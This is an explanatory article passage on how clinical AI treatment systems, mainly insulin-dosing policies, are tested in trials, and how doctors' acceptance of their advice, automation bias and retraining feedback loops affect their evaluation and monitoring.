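After an external review and a prospective deployment study, the system guided insulin treatment for 16 patients in a trial. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. None had severe low blood sugar, or high blood sugar with ketosis, a build-up of acids that can become dangerous.

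The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the system. Patients who receive insulin and daily attention in a hospital ward may improve without it. The safety evidence is also limited, because with no severe events among 16 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, report a much stronger test. Their system appears to build on RL-DITR, since several researchers worked on both and the paper refers to an earlier proof-of-concept study. They randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China to two groups. In one group, doctors reviewed the system's recommended doses on their morning rounds. In the other, three senior specialists set the doses themselves. Sensors measured glucose for five days, and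 neither patients nor doctors could see the readings.

| | With the system | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 74 |
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Patients with severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The estimated difference in time within the target range was 2.7 percentage points in the system's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Before the trial, Ying and colleagues had defined the system as non-inferior if the interval ruled out a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. The trial doesn't show that the system was better than the specialists, but matching specialists with more than ten years' experience would be valuable in hospitals that have no such specialists.

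The safety evidence is still modest. No severe events occurred among 75 patients, but the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and those who had severe infections or surgery during their stay. Many of these patients are harder to dose.

Other kinds of system have also succeeded in trials, but those results don't automatically apply to these policies. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different technologies. HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 300 hospital patients to an automated oxygen device or to manual adjustment by staff. Patients spent 85% of the time in the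 target oxygen range with the device and 63% with manual adjustment. This shows that hospitals can run randomised trials of systems that make frequent adjustments, but it isn't evidence for policies that learn from clinicians' records.

Sepsis treatment is harder to study than glucose or oxygen control because the outcome that matters most is death, whereas glucose and oxygen readings can show a difference within hours or days. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 27% would need about 3,500 patients in each group. That is expensive but possible, given that the recent vasopressin trial included 3,959 patients.

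### Testing the doctor and the system together

Doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation. The result, which Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy, determines patients' treatment. Its quality depends heavily on whether doctors can recognise bad advice.

Suppose doctors working alone choose well in 85% of decisions. They follow 90% of a system's good recommendations and 70% of its bad ones, and otherwise choose as they would alone.

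| System's good recommendations | Good decisions by doctors with the system |
|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 80% | 84% |

A policy's performance alone can't show what will happen when doctors use it. The better system raises the share of good decisions by 6 points, while the weaker one lowers it slightly. But if doctors followed only 20% of the bad recommendations, even the weaker system would bring the share to about 92%.

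Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because poor recommendations did not have detectably less influence than good ones. A clinician term could make bad advice harder to notice, because a policy trained on doctors' decisions is likely to repeat their common mistakes, which look most normal to other doctors. The calculation above is optimistic because it assumes that doctors who reject bad advice choose as well as usual.

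In the insulin trial, doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Nearly all of them may have been good, which would fit the results, but doctors would also have accepted about this many if they had stopped checking. Eight rejections are too few to show whether doctors could catch a dangerous dose. Researchers can test this more directly by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong into simulated cases.

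Zhao recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how doctors can override it, how long they take to respond and when they ask for help. Frequent unimportant alerts can lead doctors to ignore the important ones.

A trial's analysis also has to include the patients whose doctors overrode the system. Doctors are more likely to override advice for unusual or very ill patients, so leaving these patients out would make the system's group look healthier than the control group and undo the benefit of randomisation. If the same doctors treat both groups, advice about one patient may affect how they treat another, so some trials will need to randomise whole wards or time periods.

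Once a hospital uses a system, the system's advice changes the records that developers may use to train the next version. Suppose doctors choose treatment A for 60% of patients in some clinical state and B for 40%. If a system always recommends A, and doctors follow it half the time and otherwise choose as before, the new records will show A in 80% of cases. The system's agreement with doctors will have risen from 60% to 80%, although the system hasn't improved.

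If a policy is retrained on those records, its clinician term will pull it more strongly towards A, and it will have half as many examples of B to learn from. If doctors' own habits then shift to match the 80%, A will appear in 90% of cases in the next set of records. A support constraint might eventually exclude B, even if B is the better treatment.

To detect this, a hospital would need to record what the system recommended, what the doctor intended before seeing the advice and what the patient received. Zhao's last step also includes monitoring treatments, overrides, data quality and outcomes for different patient groups, with a review or a return to the earlier system if these change substantially. Withholding the advice in some wards or periods would give the hospital a current comparison, which records from before the system was introduced can't provide.
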